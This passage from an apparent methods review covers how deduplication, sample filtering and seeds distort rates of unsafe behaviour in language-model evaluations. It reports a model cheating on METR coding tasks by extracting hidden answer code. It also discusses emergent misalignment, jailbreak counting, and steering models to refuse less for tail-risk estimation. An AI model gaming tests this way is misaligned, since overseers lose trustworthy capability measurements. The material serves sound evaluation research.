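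Random deletion does little harm if the evaluator only wants an average over many requests. If the request with 100 paraphrases is one of 100 equally weighted requests, its standard error of 8.8 points adds less than 0.1 points to the error of the overall average. Random deletion does much more harm if the evaluator is searching for the wordings that make a model misbehave.

### Weighting prompts instead of deleting them

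Near-duplicates are worth deleting because they give too much weight to one request and make a result look more precise than it is. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate the second effect for the 200 harmful queries in *FUSE*, their framework for testing dangerous capabilities. At a Jaccard threshold of 0.80, these count as 162 separate queries, so a confidence interval that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

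They also say that the duplicates do not shift the mean in expectation, which is true if the number of copies is unrelated to how the model responds. It would be false if, for example, the test set's writers produced more variants of blunt requests, which models tend to refuse.

An evaluator can deal with both problems without deleting anything. To stop one request from dominating, the evaluator gives each request a total weight of 1 and divides that weight equally among the request's wordings. Each of the 100 paraphrases above then has a weight of 1/100, and together they count as much as a request with a single wording. Someone still has to decide which prompts belong together, but a grouping mistake changes the weights without losing any data.

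For the precision problem, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. Let s(i) be the score on question i, m the mean over all n questions, and SE the usual standard error. Then

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s(i) − m)(s(j) − m)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If questions in a cluster tend to score above or below the mean together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If their scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error hardly changes. When each request has equal weight, the evaluator can use a simpler calculation, averaging the scores within each request and computing the usual standard error from those averages.

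Miller applied the correction to three existing tests, using Anthropic's models. Two of them, DROP and RACE-H, ask several questions about each passage. The third, MGSM, has 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages. The last column gives the equivalent number of independent questions, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / usual SE | Equivalent independent questions |
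|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

Additional questions from the same cluster add some information, since all three equivalent sample sizes are larger than the number of clusters. Keeping one question per passage in DROP would leave 588 observations, while the full set is worth about 1,030 independent ones. The size of the correction varies a lot between tests, so evaluators should calculate it from the scores rather than guess it from how similar the questions look. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this from a table of scored items. The method needs a reasonable number of clusters, so it isn't useful for a test set that consists of one request and its paraphrases.

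The choice of weights can also affect comparisons between models. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) clustered the prompts of four benchmarks by how well various models did on them. They scored the models on only the central prompt of each cluster, or on all prompts with unequal weights, and some models moved five places in the ranking. When they tried 100,000 sets of random weights, a model's accuracy changed by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks. On one of these, the logical inference test ANLI, the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings.

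Most of the 10% could be noise. For a model that gets half of 1,200 prompts right, random weights of this kind give a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the most extreme of 100,000 weightings should be about 6 points from the average. The result shows that close rankings are fragile, and a benchmark with no duplicates would probably give much the same result.

### Chatbot Arena's limit on common prompts

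Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer, ranks models by these votes. It limits duplicate prompts without removing them completely. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, explain that many first-time users type a greeting such as "hello". They worried that these prompts would skew the ranking, so they limited the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 and mostly greetings, to 25 occurrences each. This removed about 8.6% of the votes.

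A greeting that users sent 1,000 times now counts 25 times, still 25 times as much as a prompt sent once. The limit is a compromise between weighting prompts by real use and weighting every distinct prompt equally. Li and colleagues also published the votes with duplicates tagged, so others can recalculate the ranking with and without them. They did not report in the announcement how much the ranking changed.

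Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* looked at where duplicates come from, using 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. It counted two prompts as duplicates if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, a threshold the researchers chose by reading examples. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on any earlier day. Variations of "hi" in different languages made up 2.1% of the data. Other duplicates were questions known to confuse language models, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". These became more common in August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o.

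Many of the rest came from users who voted on a prompt and then sent it again to two new models. Arena welcomes these repeats because they show how one person judges several pairs of models on the same prompt. They are much more useful for ranking models than repeated greetings are, but evaluators can't tell the two apart by similarity score. Evaluators should find out why prompts were repeated before deleting duplicates.

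### Missing evidence on prompt deduplication

No published experiment seems to have removed only near-duplicate prompts from an evaluation and compared the results, though several studies come close. The SMART method, which removes similar questions, left the ranking of 29 models almost unchanged on three question sets, with rank correlations between 0.95 and 0.98. But it also removed easy questions and questions that were probably in the models' training data, and the three filters were only tested together. On ARC, a set of science questions, the easy filter flagged 64% of the questions and the similarity filter only 13%, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of deduplication.

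*FlexiSLM* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a speech model. Deleting test prompts that also occurred in the model's training data changed the scores but not the ranking. However, this tests for overlap with the training data, not repetition within the test set. *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024) and *Benchmark Shadows* (2026) deleted duplicates from the training data, which changes the model itself.

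The most relevant evidence comes from another experiment by Ailem and colleagues, who built up each benchmark one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt least similar to those already chosen. On ANLI, every model got only about half of the first 400 prompts right, which the researchers take as a sign that this method picks the hardest prompts first. When they added prompts at random instead, accuracy stayed close to the score on the full benchmark. Two other benchmarks showed the same pattern, but a set of news articles to summarise did not. Choosing the least similar prompts is more extreme than deleting near-copies, but the experiment shows that selecting for variety can change how hard a test is.

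An evaluator who has already scored a full set of prompts can test the effect of deduplication with little extra work. They can delete near-duplicates from the scored records at several similarity thresholds and recalculate the rate of the behaviour each time. Deleting the same number of prompts at random would show how much of any change comes from having a smaller set.

### Deleting duplicate outputs

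Repeated outputs across independent draws for one prompt show how often the model gives each answer. Suppose an evaluator takes 100 draws and gets 95 nearly identical refusals and five compliant answers that all differ from one another. The measured rate of compliance is 5%. Removing near-duplicates leaves one refusal and five compliant answers, which raises the rate to 5 out of 6, or 83%.

The error grows with the sample size. In 1,000 draws, we would expect about 950 refusals and 50 compliant answers. If deduplication still reduces the refusals to one and the compliant answers all differ, the compliance rate after deduplication is 50 out of 51, or 98%. As the sample grows, this estimate approaches 100% instead of the true rate of 5%.

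Deduplication can also hide behaviour. If the five compliant answers are nearly identical and the 95 refusals all differ, one compliant answer remains among 96 outputs, and the rate falls to about 1%. The rate can even fall to zero, because short answers such as "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" count as duplicates at a string-similarity threshold of 0.9. A script that keeps the first copy may then delete every compliant answer because a refusal came earlier. In all these cases, the result depends on how much the model varies its wording of each kind of answer.

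Evaluators should remove copies that come from a reused seed or a cache, but they can't identify these from the text alone, since a model may well write the same short refusal under 95 different seeds. They should use the log of seeds and cached responses to find the copies, and keep identical texts that came from separate draws.

Evaluators sometimes delete duplicates to reduce scoring work, but they can save as much work by storing each text once with the number of times it occurred. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach in a competition for search engines. The organisers grouped near-duplicate passages, had assessors judge one passage from each group and gave its label to the others. In the example above, an evaluator would score six texts instead of 100, count the refusal 95 times and still get 5%.

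One scoring error now affects a whole group. If the scorer wrongly marks the single refusal as compliant, the measured rate jumps from 5% to 100%. For exact copies, checking the labels of the largest groups by hand is enough. For near-duplicates, the evaluator should also score a few randomly chosen members of each group, in case it contains both refusals and compliant answers.

### When to count distinct outputs

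Deduplication makes sense when the aim is to find as many kinds of failure as possible. Developers who want to fix a model's failures need to see each kind at least once, and gain little from reading the same one 50 times. The length of the resulting list should not be reported as a failure rate. Two lists are comparable only if they come from the same number of draws and the same similarity threshold. The original counts are worth keeping because the estimate of unseen behaviours depends on them.

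*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses a count of this kind for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse. It breaks each jailbreak into its component techniques, ignores those that all of them share and calculates the Jaccard similarity R(u,v) of every pair from the rest. Each jailbreak v has a weight w(v), and the effective number of jailbreaks is

effective number = (Σ w(v))² / Σ w(u) w(v) R(u,v), where the lower sum runs over all pairs, including each jailbreak with itself.

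When all jailbreaks have equal weight and every pair is equally similar, this becomes the formula for effective sample size, with similarity in place of correlation. It needs no similarity threshold, because it counts partly similar jailbreaks as partly separate.

The effective number can be smaller than the number of different ideas. If eight of ten equally weighted jailbreaks use exactly the same techniques and the other two share none with them or each other, there are three ideas, but the effective number is 100/66, or about 1.5. Like the order-2 counts described earlier, the measure gives little weight to rare items. The effective number is useful for showing that a long list of successful attacks is mostly one attack, but a developer who has to fix all three weaknesses needs the plain count.

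## Discarding samples before scoring

Deduplication deletes outputs because they resemble one another. Other filters drop an output if a script can't find an answer in it, it stops at the length limit, the request returned an error, or a judge finds it incoherent. Some drop refusals, or runs in which the model seems to have cheated. Each of these filters changes the behaviour rate if outputs that show the behaviour are more or less likely to pass it than outputs that don't.

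### How a filter changes a rate

Let b be the true behaviour rate, s(1) the chance that a draw with the behaviour survives the filter, and s(0) the chance that a draw without it does. The rate among the kept draws is the true rate times the chance of keeping such draws, divided by the overall share kept:

reported rate = b × s(1) / [b × s(1) + (1 − b) × s(0)]

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 4% of draws, and the filter keeps half of these and 95% of the others. Out of 1,000 draws, 40 show the behaviour and 20 of them survive, along with 912 of the other 960. The reported rate is 20/932, or about 2.1%. The filter dropped only 6.8% of the draws but nearly halved the rate. If the two survival rates were swapped, the reported rate would be 38/518, or about 7.3%. Taking more draws narrows the error bars but does not correct the bias.

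The filter multiplies the odds of the behaviour by s(1)/s(0), so it introduces no bias when survival does not depend on the behaviour, however many samples it drops. A random crash that loses 30% of all samples only makes the estimate less precise.

With several prompts, the evaluator should still average within each prompt before averaging across prompts, because the filter may drop more draws from some prompts than from others. This does not help if a prompt loses all its draws.

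### Failed requests

In Mirzaei's comparison of reasoning methods, failed requests removed whole questions. One method, Best-of-N, puts eight of the model's own solutions into a single prompt and asks it to choose among them. The server allowed 4,096 tokens per request, and 151 requests failed because they exceeded this limit. Hard questions tend to have long solutions, so most of the questions removed were hard.

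For the smallest model, 78 of 150 competition mathematics questions survived. Its ordinary step-by-step answers were right on 67.9% of those 78 questions, but on only 47.3% of all 150. These percentages correspond to 53 and 71 correct answers, so the model got 18 of the 72 discarded questions right. In terms of the formula, 75% of the questions it answered correctly survived, compared with 32% of those it got wrong.

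The failures also affected a conclusion about a method that makes the model reflect on its answer and try again. On the remaining questions, this method scored 11.1 points below repeated sampling at equal cost, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.143). On the full set, the gap was smaller, at 8.9 points, but significant (p = 0.043).

One clue was that the longest surviving Best-of-N run had generated 3,997 tokens, just under the limit. Mirzaei quadrupled the limit and reran the missing questions, and the longest run then had 7,192 tokens.

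Resending failed requests under the old limit could have hidden the problem. Many pipelines retry with new random numbers until a request succeeds, so the record looks complete. But if failure depends on the answer, the kept draws have the same distribution as if the evaluator had discarded the failures. In the example above, an evaluator who retried every dropped draw would have all 1,000 records and still report 2.1%. The pipeline should therefore log failed attempts as well as successful ones.

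### Truncated and unreadable replies

A limit on answer length can have a similar effect. Mirzaei stopped every output at 1,024 tokens and marked answers with no readable result as wrong, which affected 16% of the competition questions for one method on the smallest model. Methods that draw several solutions lost far fewer questions, because only some of the solutions have to finish.

Mirzaei then repeated the analysis using only questions that every method had answered, which left 109 of 150 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N was 2.4 points below repeated sampling on all 150 questions (p = 0.411), but 2.7 points above it on the 109 (p = 0.024). Mirzaei does not treat either result as automatically correct, because the excluded questions are the longer and harder ones.

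The better rule depends on where the limit comes from. If users of the system face the same limit, an unfinished answer should count as a failure. If the evaluator set the limit to save money, raising it is better than choosing between the two rules.

Even a small share of unreadable replies can matter if the analysis needs a complete set of answers to every question. In a second experiment, Ali had 24 models answer 500 multiple-choice questions, with the options in four orders. A script could not read 1.3% of the 48,000 replies, and Ali scored them as wrong. That choice can change the overall accuracy by at most 1.3 points. But the unreadable replies were spread over 217 questions, so dropping every affected question would remove 43% of the test.

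Ali used these answers to test whether models tend to get certain questions right or wrong together, beyond what their general skill explains. The result was barely significant with all the questions and not significant without the 217 questions. The unreadable replies may have contributed to the pattern, or the remaining questions may have been too few to detect it.

### Incoherent answers

Researchers studying emergent misalignment often filter out incoherent text. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This training can also make the model less coherent, so researchers have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how safe and ethical it is) and for coherence. They usually count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence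 score is above 50.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) justifies the coherence threshold on the usual grounds that gibberish and refusals may get low alignment scores without being harmful. Nadaf (2026) makes a similar point in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Without a threshold, the misalignment rate would rise whenever a model became less fluent.

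An evaluator applying the coherence threshold can either count incoherent answers as not misaligned or drop them from the calculation. Nadaf reports the misaligned share both ways for an experiment that pushed a model towards misalignment by altering its internal activations. At the strongest setting in the planned range, 98.1% of answers were coherent and 45.4% of all answers were misaligned. One step further, only 4.7% were coherent. The misaligned share of all answers fell to 5.4%, which could look like recovery, but the share among coherent answers was 87.4%.

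The 5.4% and the 4.7% must be averaged differently, since coherent misaligned answers cannot outnumber coherent ones. The difference between them is tiny compared with the gap between 5.4% and 87.4%. Neither figure describes the model well by itself, because nearly all of its output was gibberish.

The threshold made no difference to the models that Nadaf fine-tuned, since all their answers passed it. It matters more in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), for which Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets. The average share of coherent answers fell in every model, by up to 26.5 percentage points. They measure misalignment only among the coherent answers and warn that, where coherence drops a lot, these may be a small and skewed subset. Comparing a model before and after training may then mean comparing two differently filtered samples.

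The coherence cut-off varies between studies. Domingues and colleagues drop answers that score exactly 50, while Nadaf keeps them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) uses 50 for most experiments but 99 for one variant, to keep only clearly coherent answers.

Small differences in a cut-off can matter because judges tend to use a few round numbers. On 2,100 answers from one set of fine-tuned models, Nadaf's judge used only ten different alignment scores, and 20 and 30 made up more than four fifths of all the scores it gave. The misalignment rate therefore depends heavily on whether a score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same outputs with different judges, with and without the boundary value, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%.

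A technical fault can also make a coherence filter discard every sample. Nadaf considered reading scores from the judge's first token, but found that this judge outputs numbers one digit at a time. A coherence score of 85 would have been read as 8, and every answer would have failed the threshold with no error message.

### Refusals and off-topic answers

Dropping refusals before scoring changes what the rate measures. On the example prompt, the model complies fully in 2% of all draws. Only a tenth of the draws are not refusals, and full compliance makes up 20% of those. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes the 20% for the rate across all draws will overestimate the risk tenfold.

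Domingues and colleagues decide whether to count refusals according to the behaviour they are testing. For dangerous content, they keep refusals in the total because a refusal is the desired outcome. For hallucination, they compare each answer with known facts, and they drop refusals because a refusal contains nothing to compare. They report the refusal rate separately. That rate matters because a model that refuses 90 of 100 questions and invents facts in five of the other ten has a hallucination rate of 50%, although users would see invented facts in only 5% of replies.

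Some studies also drop answers that are too close to the training task, because bad financial advice from a model trained to give it does not show that the problem has spread. In one of Nadaf's comparisons, this filter lowered two models' misalignment rates by about a third, from 33.7% to 22.6% and from 33.3% to 20.9%, and widened the gap between them from 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

When a pipeline has several filters, their order affects the reasons reported for dropping samples. *Conditional misalignment* first drops answers that are mostly code (or recipes, in another experiment), then incoherent answers, and finally those with no numerical alignment score, such as refusals. An incoherent answer that is mostly code is therefore counted under the code filter. A different order would leave the same answers but change how many each filter appears to drop.

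### Runs in which the model cheats

A model may pass a capability test by breaking the task's rules. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test contained over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

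METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
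|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have succeeded as often in them as in its honest attempts at similar tasks. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the estimate is too high. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon. This helps explain why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

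Counting the runs as failures measures how often the model completes a task within the rules, while counting them as successes measures how often it gets a passing mark by any means. Neither shows whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Finding that out would require closing the loopholes and running the task again. METR considers none of the three values robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model is not far ahead of its competitors.

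An evaluator measuring how often the model cheats needs to count these runs, because discarding them would reduce the measured rate to zero.

### Keeping the best of several outputs

Some pipelines draw several outputs for each prompt and score only one. Picking that output at random leaves the average behaviour rate unchanged. But suppose a pipeline draws eight outputs for the example prompt, where the model fully complies 2% of the time, and keeps the most helpful one. The scored output will show full compliance whenever at least one of the eight does, which happens about 15% of the time (1 − 0.98⁸). The same reasoning underlies pass@k, a measure of capability. If the pipeline keeps the safest output instead, full compliance almost never appears, because all eight outputs would have to comply.

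The rule for choosing a solution also affects measured capability. Mirzaei compared two rules on the same eight solutions to each of the 150 competition questions. Under one, the model picked the solution it rated best. Under the other, the script took the most common answer.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy of one draw | Model's choice from eight | Most common answer of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
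| 1.5 billion | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

For the 3-billion-parameter model, the two rules differ by 17 points on the same outputs. Letting that model choose was no better than taking a single sample. The smallest model picked the first solution about three quarters of the time.

Mirzaei's code initially scored the most common answer when it should have scored the model's choice. Nothing in the results looked wrong, and the error was discovered only because a separate calculation gave a different number. Storing all eight outputs and recording which one the pipeline selected makes it possible to find and correct such errors.

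If a product always generates eight answers and shows users the best one, an evaluation of the product should measure the selected answer. The result describes the product, including its selection step, and should not be used as the model's own behaviour rate.

### When dropping samples is justified

The main argument for filtering is that some samples do not measure the intended behaviour. A failed request may return no text, and a string of random words is not dangerous advice, whatever alignment score a judge gives it. Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment as a real change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability, so counting gibberish as misaligned would mix the two.

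This is a good reason to report a rate among coherent answers, as long as it is labelled as such. The report should also state how many answers were incoherent, since users would receive those too. The remaining answers may still be unrepresentative. For example, if a model becomes incoherent mainly on the prompts where it would otherwise have given harmful advice, the filter removes the cases that matter most.

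Evaluators can keep the filter and still show its effect by reporting each model's share of samples dropped for each reason, and the result under each reasonable scoring rule. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), another study of emergent misalignment, reports both a rate among scored answers and a raw rate of unsafe answers. Domingues and colleagues check whether the ranking of their models holds under 15 combinations of coherence and alignment thresholds. In their checklist, Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to state their thresholds, whether a score equal to the threshold counts, and how they combine scores.

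### Bounds for the dropped samples

Evaluators can also calculate how much the dropped samples could matter at most. Let K be the share of samples kept and r the behaviour rate among them. If none of the dropped samples showed the behaviour, the overall rate is the lower bound below. If all of them did, it is the upper bound:

lower bound = K × r

upper bound = K × r + (1 − K)

The distance between the bounds equals the share of samples dropped. In the example with a true rate of 4%, the bounds are 2.0% and 8.8%. The table also gives the bounds for two of the measured cases.

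| Case | Share dropped | Rate among kept | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 6.8% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Correct answers in Mirzaei, after failed requests | 48% | 67.9% | 35.3% | 83.3% |
| Misaligned answers in Nadaf, beyond the planned range | 95.3% | 87.4% | 4.1% | 99.4% |

The full result in Mirzaei's case, 47.3%, lies between the bounds. In Nadaf's case, the bounds are so far apart that readers can infer almost nothing about the other answers from the rate among coherent ones.

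The bounds are wider for the difference between two models. If the evaluator discards 5% of one model's samples and 10% of the other's, the difference between their rates is uncertain by 15 points. None of these bounds include sampling error, which the evaluator has to add.

For rare behaviour, the upper bound is often too high to be useful. A filter that drops 5% of draws puts the bound at 5% or more, even if the behaviour never occurs. The evaluator can get a better estimate by scoring a random selection of the dropped outputs. In the worked example, the filter dropped 68 of 1,000 draws, and 20 of those showed the behaviour. A random half of those 68 would contain about ten cases on average, which suggests about 20 among all the dropped draws. Adding the 20 cases among the kept draws gives 40 in 1,000, which matches the true rate of 4%.

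Domingues and colleagues did something similar to check their judges. They labelled 425 answers by hand, including 80 of the 25,623 that their coherence threshold had excluded in an earlier run. Failed requests leave no text to read, so the evaluator has to fix the cause and resend them.

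## Effects on estimates of unsafe behaviour

Miscounting independent draws distorts estimates most when a behaviour is rare, because the usual result is then zero. For the example prompt, a record of 100 outputs with no full compliance could come from 100 independent draws, which would produce that result 13% of the time, or from 100 copies of one draw, which would produce it 98% of the time.

### What a result of zero can rule out

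A zero doesn't prove that the behaviour never happens, but it does put an upper bound on its rate. The 95% upper bound is the rate b at which n independent draws would still contain no case 5% of the time:

(1 − b)^n = 0.05, so b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large

| Independent draws | Chance of missing a 2% behaviour | 95% upper bound if no case appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
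| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 20 | 67% | 14% |
| 100 | 13% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 0.3% |

If an evaluator has 100 copies of a single safe response, they can rule out only rates of unsafe behaviour above 95%, at 95% confidence. An evaluator who mistakes the copies for independent draws will report an upper bound of 3%, about thirty times too low.

If some draws are copied more often than others, the upper bound depends on the number of different draws, not the effective sample size. In the earlier example with overlapping seeds, 100 outputs used only seeds 1 to 19 and had an effective sample size of about 15. But each of the 19 draws was an independent chance to observe the behaviour, so the probability of missing a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time is 0.98^19, or 68%, and the upper bound is about 15%.

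The same bound applies to the average rate of unsafe answers over many prompts if each prompt has equal weight and its own seed. If prompt i has rate b(i) and the average over n prompts is B, the chance of seeing no unsafe answer in one draw per prompt is the product of the terms 1 − b(i), which is never larger than (1 − B)^n. If 876 different prompts produce no unsafe answer in one draw each, the average rate is therefore below about 0.34% with 95% confidence. The upper bound on the rate for any single prompt is still 95%, because that prompt was sampled only once. If all the prompts share a seed, the bound on the average fails too, because in the worst case the whole run gives no more information than one draw.

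Even a valid upper bound of 0.3% is weak for a widely used system. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. This model produces one harmful answer a day on average. An evaluator using ordinary sampling would need about three million independent draws with no harmful answers to lower the upper bound to one in a million.

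### How often refusals change between seeds

In a study published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, Larsen measured how much refusals vary. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the 876 AdvBench and HarmBench prompts whose deduplication we discussed earlier. Each model answered every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 20 answers per prompt and 70,080 in total across the four models. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers of two of the models.

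A prompt "flips" if its answers do not all get the same label. The table gives the share of prompts that flipped, based on the Claude judge's labels.

| Model | Greedy | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
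| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The last column is higher partly because it covers 20 answers instead of five, which gives each prompt more chances to flip. Our example prompt, which the model refuses 90% of the time, would flip in 41% of sets of five answers and 88% of sets of 20. Flip rates are therefore comparable only between studies that sampled the same number of answers per prompt.

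Larsen also calculated how often a single answer to a prompt has the same label as the majority of its answers. For Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama judge, one answer matched the majority of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time, the majority of three answers matched it 95.1% of the time, and the majority of ten matched it 97.8% of the time. When compared with the majority across five seeds at the same temperature, one answer matched 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding, 95.1% at T = 0.3, 92.8% at T = 0.7 and 90.3% at T = 1. Larsen recommends one sample for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and ten when pooling temperatures.

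A few draws are enough to find a model's typical response to a prompt, but not to find rare behaviour. The model complies with the example prompt 2% of the time, but the majority label is "refusal", so a single refusal counts as agreement. Three draws would miss the compliance 94% of the time.

The agreement figures are also somewhat too high, because the reference answer comes from the same samples. If we pick one of 20 answers at random, the chance that it has the most common label is that label's share of the 20. Larsen reports this share as the Safety Stability Index, so the 92.5% is the average of that index and not an independent check of it. If a model is equally likely to refuse or comply with a prompt, one answer would match the majority of its own set of five 69% of the time, but the majority of a fresh set only 50% of the time. The inflation is much smaller for the many prompts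 that always get the same label.

### Where the flips come from

Requests for copyrighted text get the least consistent answers. Larsen used keywords to sort the prompts into groups and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of 112 copyright prompts, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking prompts and none of the 15 about self-harm. Answers to copyright prompts fully complied 45.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B complied in 5.9% of all its answers, so if both figures describe the same answers, nearly all of its compliant answers were to copyright prompts.

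The group figures correspond to about 132 unstable prompts in copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, but Larsen's overall figure for Llama corresponds to only about 125. The groups may overlap or describe different data. Despite this discrepancy, the unstable prompts are so concentrated that the flip rate depends heavily on how many copyright prompts the test set contains. The flip rate also combines very different failures, such as reproducing song lyrics and explaining how to build a weapon.

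Some flips come from the judge instead of the model. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers they both labelled. When Larsen kept only the answers they agreed on, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. We cannot attribute the whole drop to judge errors, because judges tend to disagree on borderline answers, where a model is also most likely to vary, and because dropping answers leaves fewer chances to flip. Merging partial answers with refusals had a larger effect, reducing the average flip rate over all four models from 24.9% to 11.4%.

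Greedy decoding offers a cleaner test, because some prompts received exactly the same text five times. Any flip among these must come from the judge:

- Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers to 643 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels to only one of them. Nearly all of the model's 45 or so greedy flips therefore occurred where the text itself changed.
- Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical answers to only 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would flip about 51 by itself. The model had 81 greedy flips in total.

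The Claude judge ran at its default temperature of 1, so its labels were random draws too. Larsen suggests using a deterministic judge to separate the two sources of variation, though it would still make mistakes and repeat them.

Larsen lists seeds 42 to 46 and a batch size of 32 in vLLM, which does not establish whether all the prompts in a run shared a seed. If they did, the flip rates would not be biased, because each prompt still gets five different seeds. But the prompts would tend to flip together, so a different set of five seeds might give a noticeably different rate. Larsen's confidence interval for Llama's overall flip rate, 24.4% to 30.3%, was calculated as if the prompts were independent, so it would be too narrow. The near-duplicates that remain among the AdvBench prompts have a similar effect.

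Larsen also estimated how quickly a persistent user would get a harmful answer. At least one of the 20 answers complied in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, and in half of those the expected number of attempts was two or fewer. The estimate leaves out most of the rare behaviour, because a model that complies with a prompt 2% of the time will not comply in any of 20 answers two thirds of the time. When it does comply, its measured rate is at least 5%.

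### Harmful answers that take thousands of draws

Angell and colleagues sent five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. For each request, they compared one greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
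| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B look equally safe from their greedy answers but differ by ten points after 10,000 draws. The last column, which covers the 10,000 draws, counts a request as harmful whether the model complied once or 5,000 times, so it does not measure how often the model complies.

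Judge errors could account for part of the second column, and Angell and colleagues also name the judge as a possible source of error. Suppose a judge wrongly marks one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful. A request that never gets a harmful answer would then have a 63% chance of being counted as having got one after 10,000 draws. OLMo's figure is only 17.9%, which suggests that false alarms are not that common on every kind of answer. But an evaluator who finds one harmful answer in 10,000 should read it before reporting a rate.

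### Estimating rates too low to sample

Since plain sampling becomes too expensive at low rates, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of draws, h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model complies once in 10,000 draws, the altered one complies half the time, and each compliant answer is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model. About 250 of 500 draws from the altered model will be compliant, each with a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is (250 × 1/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. In 500 draws from the original model,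 the evaluator would see no compliance 95% of the time.

The researchers make the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations, a technique called activation steering. They can also mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or use the altered model only for the first few tokens. Their estimates required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling and generally matched its results, at rates down to about one in 10,000.

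Importance sampling can still miss behaviour. If the original model has several ways of giving a harmful answer and the altered model uses only one of them, most estimates will be too low, while a few will be far too high because a single answer gets an enormous weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage. The altered model's 500 harmful answers may look like ample evidence despite this collapse in diversity.

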